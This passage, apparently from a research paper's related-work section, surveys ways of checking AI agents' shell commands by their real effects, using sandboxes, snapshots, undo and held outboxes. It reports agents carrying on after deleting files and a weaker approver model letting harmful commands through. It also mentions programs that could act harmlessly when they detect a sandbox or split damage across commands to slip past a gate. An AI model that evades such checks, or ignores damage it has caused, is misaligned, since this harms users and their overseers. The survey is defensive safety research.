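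### From emulated tools to real runs

Judging an action by its effects is an older idea. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools. If the agent calls a banking tool, for example, the model generates a plausible response, so researchers can look for risky behaviour without building each tool or endangering a real account. But as Wu and colleagues point out, an emulated effect is the model's prediction of what a call will do, which may differ from what the code does.

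Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting an agent's actions run for real and having a person judge the results. They argued that this is much easier than checking code in advance. Their program, GoEx, lets the user undo actions where possible. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, the program limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank.

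Under this scheme, the harm lasts until somebody notices it and asks to undo it. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, works in a similar way. Each command changes the real files, but the system keeps the old versions so that the user can undo the change. The alternative was to put each command's changes in a temporary layer that the user could commit or discard, but other programs wouldn't see them there. Caper, by contrast, waits before making a change permanent, but a language model makes the decision, so nobody has to review each command.

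### When the agent reviews its own changes

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, gives the agent the first chance to undo damage. It holds every change in a temporary layer. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can make them permanent.

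Zhong and colleagues designed it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of these, a filter had checked the text of a command but not its effect. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent responded to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The researchers reasoned that an agent might correct its mistakes if it could see them.

Running an action in isolation and then judging its effects often worked in the YoloFS developers' own test. Claude Code ran 11 routine-looking commands with hidden side effects, and with YoloFS it noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task. For example, after a deployment script deleted the source folder, Claude Code mentioned the deletion but treated it as ordinary deployment behaviour.

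Wu and colleagues found the same weakness on their 102 harmful tasks. Only three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. After running a command to complete a task, an agent may see that the task is complete and stop checking. Caper consults a separate model about every command, whereas YoloFS relies on the agent to notice that something is wrong.

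Undoing the damage didn't always let the agent finish the task either. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the harmful tasks with YoloFS, compared with 60.8% under Caper, which gives a reason for each block. An undo also can't take back a password that a command has already sent. On SABER, slightly more tasks ended in harm with YoloFS than with no gate, though that difference could be due to chance.

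The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because Wu and colleagues scored the files before the user's final review. Their version also never blocked anything, although the real YoloFS can ask the user before a command reads a private file. To match Caper's result in the paired test, users would have needed to catch 28 of the 36 harmful outcomes during the final review.

### Effects that leave the sandbox

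Restoring a snapshot can't recall anything that has left the container, so Caper turns off the network and records only the attempt to connect. But some harmless commands, such as package installs, need the network. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved sites, since anything a command downloads stays in the container and disappears if Caper restores the snapshot. The request itself can still carry data out, though. They also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder, but this is of little use if the agent's next step depends on the real answer.

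Another approach is to hold outgoing effects until the whole task is ready for review. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarising them, and preparing a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. The system keeps file changes in a separate copy and messages in an outbox, then checks how the results of earlier steps led to each message. In tests, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect became permanent, while versions of existing defences stopped 14.

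*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets outside effects happen at once if software can reverse them, but holds irreversible ones. It also delays some local changes, such as writes to files. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through at once because the software can cancel them, possibly for a fee. The software queues the email and notifies the agent that it has done so. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones.

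Atomix still depends on effect categories, because it can hold an email only if a developer has labelled the email tool as irreversible. Its guarantee covers only tools with correct labels. To label a tool, the developer has to know that the call sends something out, but not how much harm the message will do. That is usually easier to know in advance, though not always, since even editing a shared document can notify a client.

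A system can also let a remote change happen and reverse it later. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report on what it changed. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the new records in place. Planarian saves the old database values before each change so that it can restore the files and the database together. Like any undo, this can't reverse what somebody has already done based on the new values.

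The outside service could also preview an action's effects. Patil and colleagues suggested that more services offer a dry run, which reports what a request would change without carrying it out. Some cloud services already let customers test whether a request would succeed. A preview of the effects would let a gate judge a remote change before it happens, but only if the preview is complete. It still wouldn't show what people will do after they receive a message.

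### One run and one judge

Caper keeps the result of the run it observed, so its effects report describes the same changes that it makes permanent. A company loses that advantage if it tests a command offline and then repeats it on a live system. The second run has different data and a working network, and some programs also depend on the date or on chance. For example, a script that deletes old backups on the first of the month would look harmless if tested on any other day.

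The report also covers only what happens while the command runs. If a command installs a program that will start the next morning, the report shows a new file but not what the program will do. Caper tells the approver to look for delayed behaviour and not to treat the absence of a network connection as proof of safety. A malicious program could also behave well when it detects a sandbox, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

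Caper reviews only shell commands. When an agent edits a file directly, the call already includes the new contents, so Wu and colleagues leave those edits to the agent's own software. A gate for browser clicks would need a working copy of the website, which the agent's user rarely has.

How much a complete report helps depends on the model that reads it. When a weaker model was the approver, the effects report reduced false blocks from 53.9% of twins to 4.9%, but it also raised the share of harmful tasks that ended in harm from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report led the weaker model to allow more commands, including some that it should have blocked.

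### A real baseline, but no measure of lost options

An impact measure usually needs a simulator to supply its baseline, but Caper can use its snapshot, which records a real state. If nothing else changes the container while the command runs, the snapshot is the stepwise inaction baseline that Krakovna and colleagues use, in which the agent skips only its latest action. On a shared database, other people may make changes during the run, and a gate would have to separate their changes from the agent's.

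The snapshot could also replace some of the simulated futures that reveal delayed effects. A gate could keep two real copies, one with the command's changes and one without, and let both run for an hour. Caper doesn't do this, and few users would wait that long for an ordinary command.

The other half of an impact measure is the deviation, but the effects report only lists what changed and doesn't measure which options were lost. Deleting 4,000 temporary files produces a longer list of changes than deleting one irreplaceable source file. The approver has to work out from the names and contents which files the computer can regenerate. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the approver blocked a database migration because the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB with no backup. It was right, since the command had deleted three tables, but a database can also shrink without losing data when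 someone removes unused space.

A gate could use a sandbox to test some options directly. GoEx already does this for undo commands by copying a folder, running an action and its proposed undo on the copy, and checking whether the contents match the original. A gate could likewise try a few tasks the project's owner needs to be able to do, such as compiling the code or retrieving last week's version, before and after the agent's command. Each task would serve as an auxiliary goal, as in attainable utility, but the gate would attempt it instead of calculating a value for it. After `make clean && make`, the gate would still be able to retrieve last week's version in the project that lost only temporary files, but not in the one that lost its source code and history.
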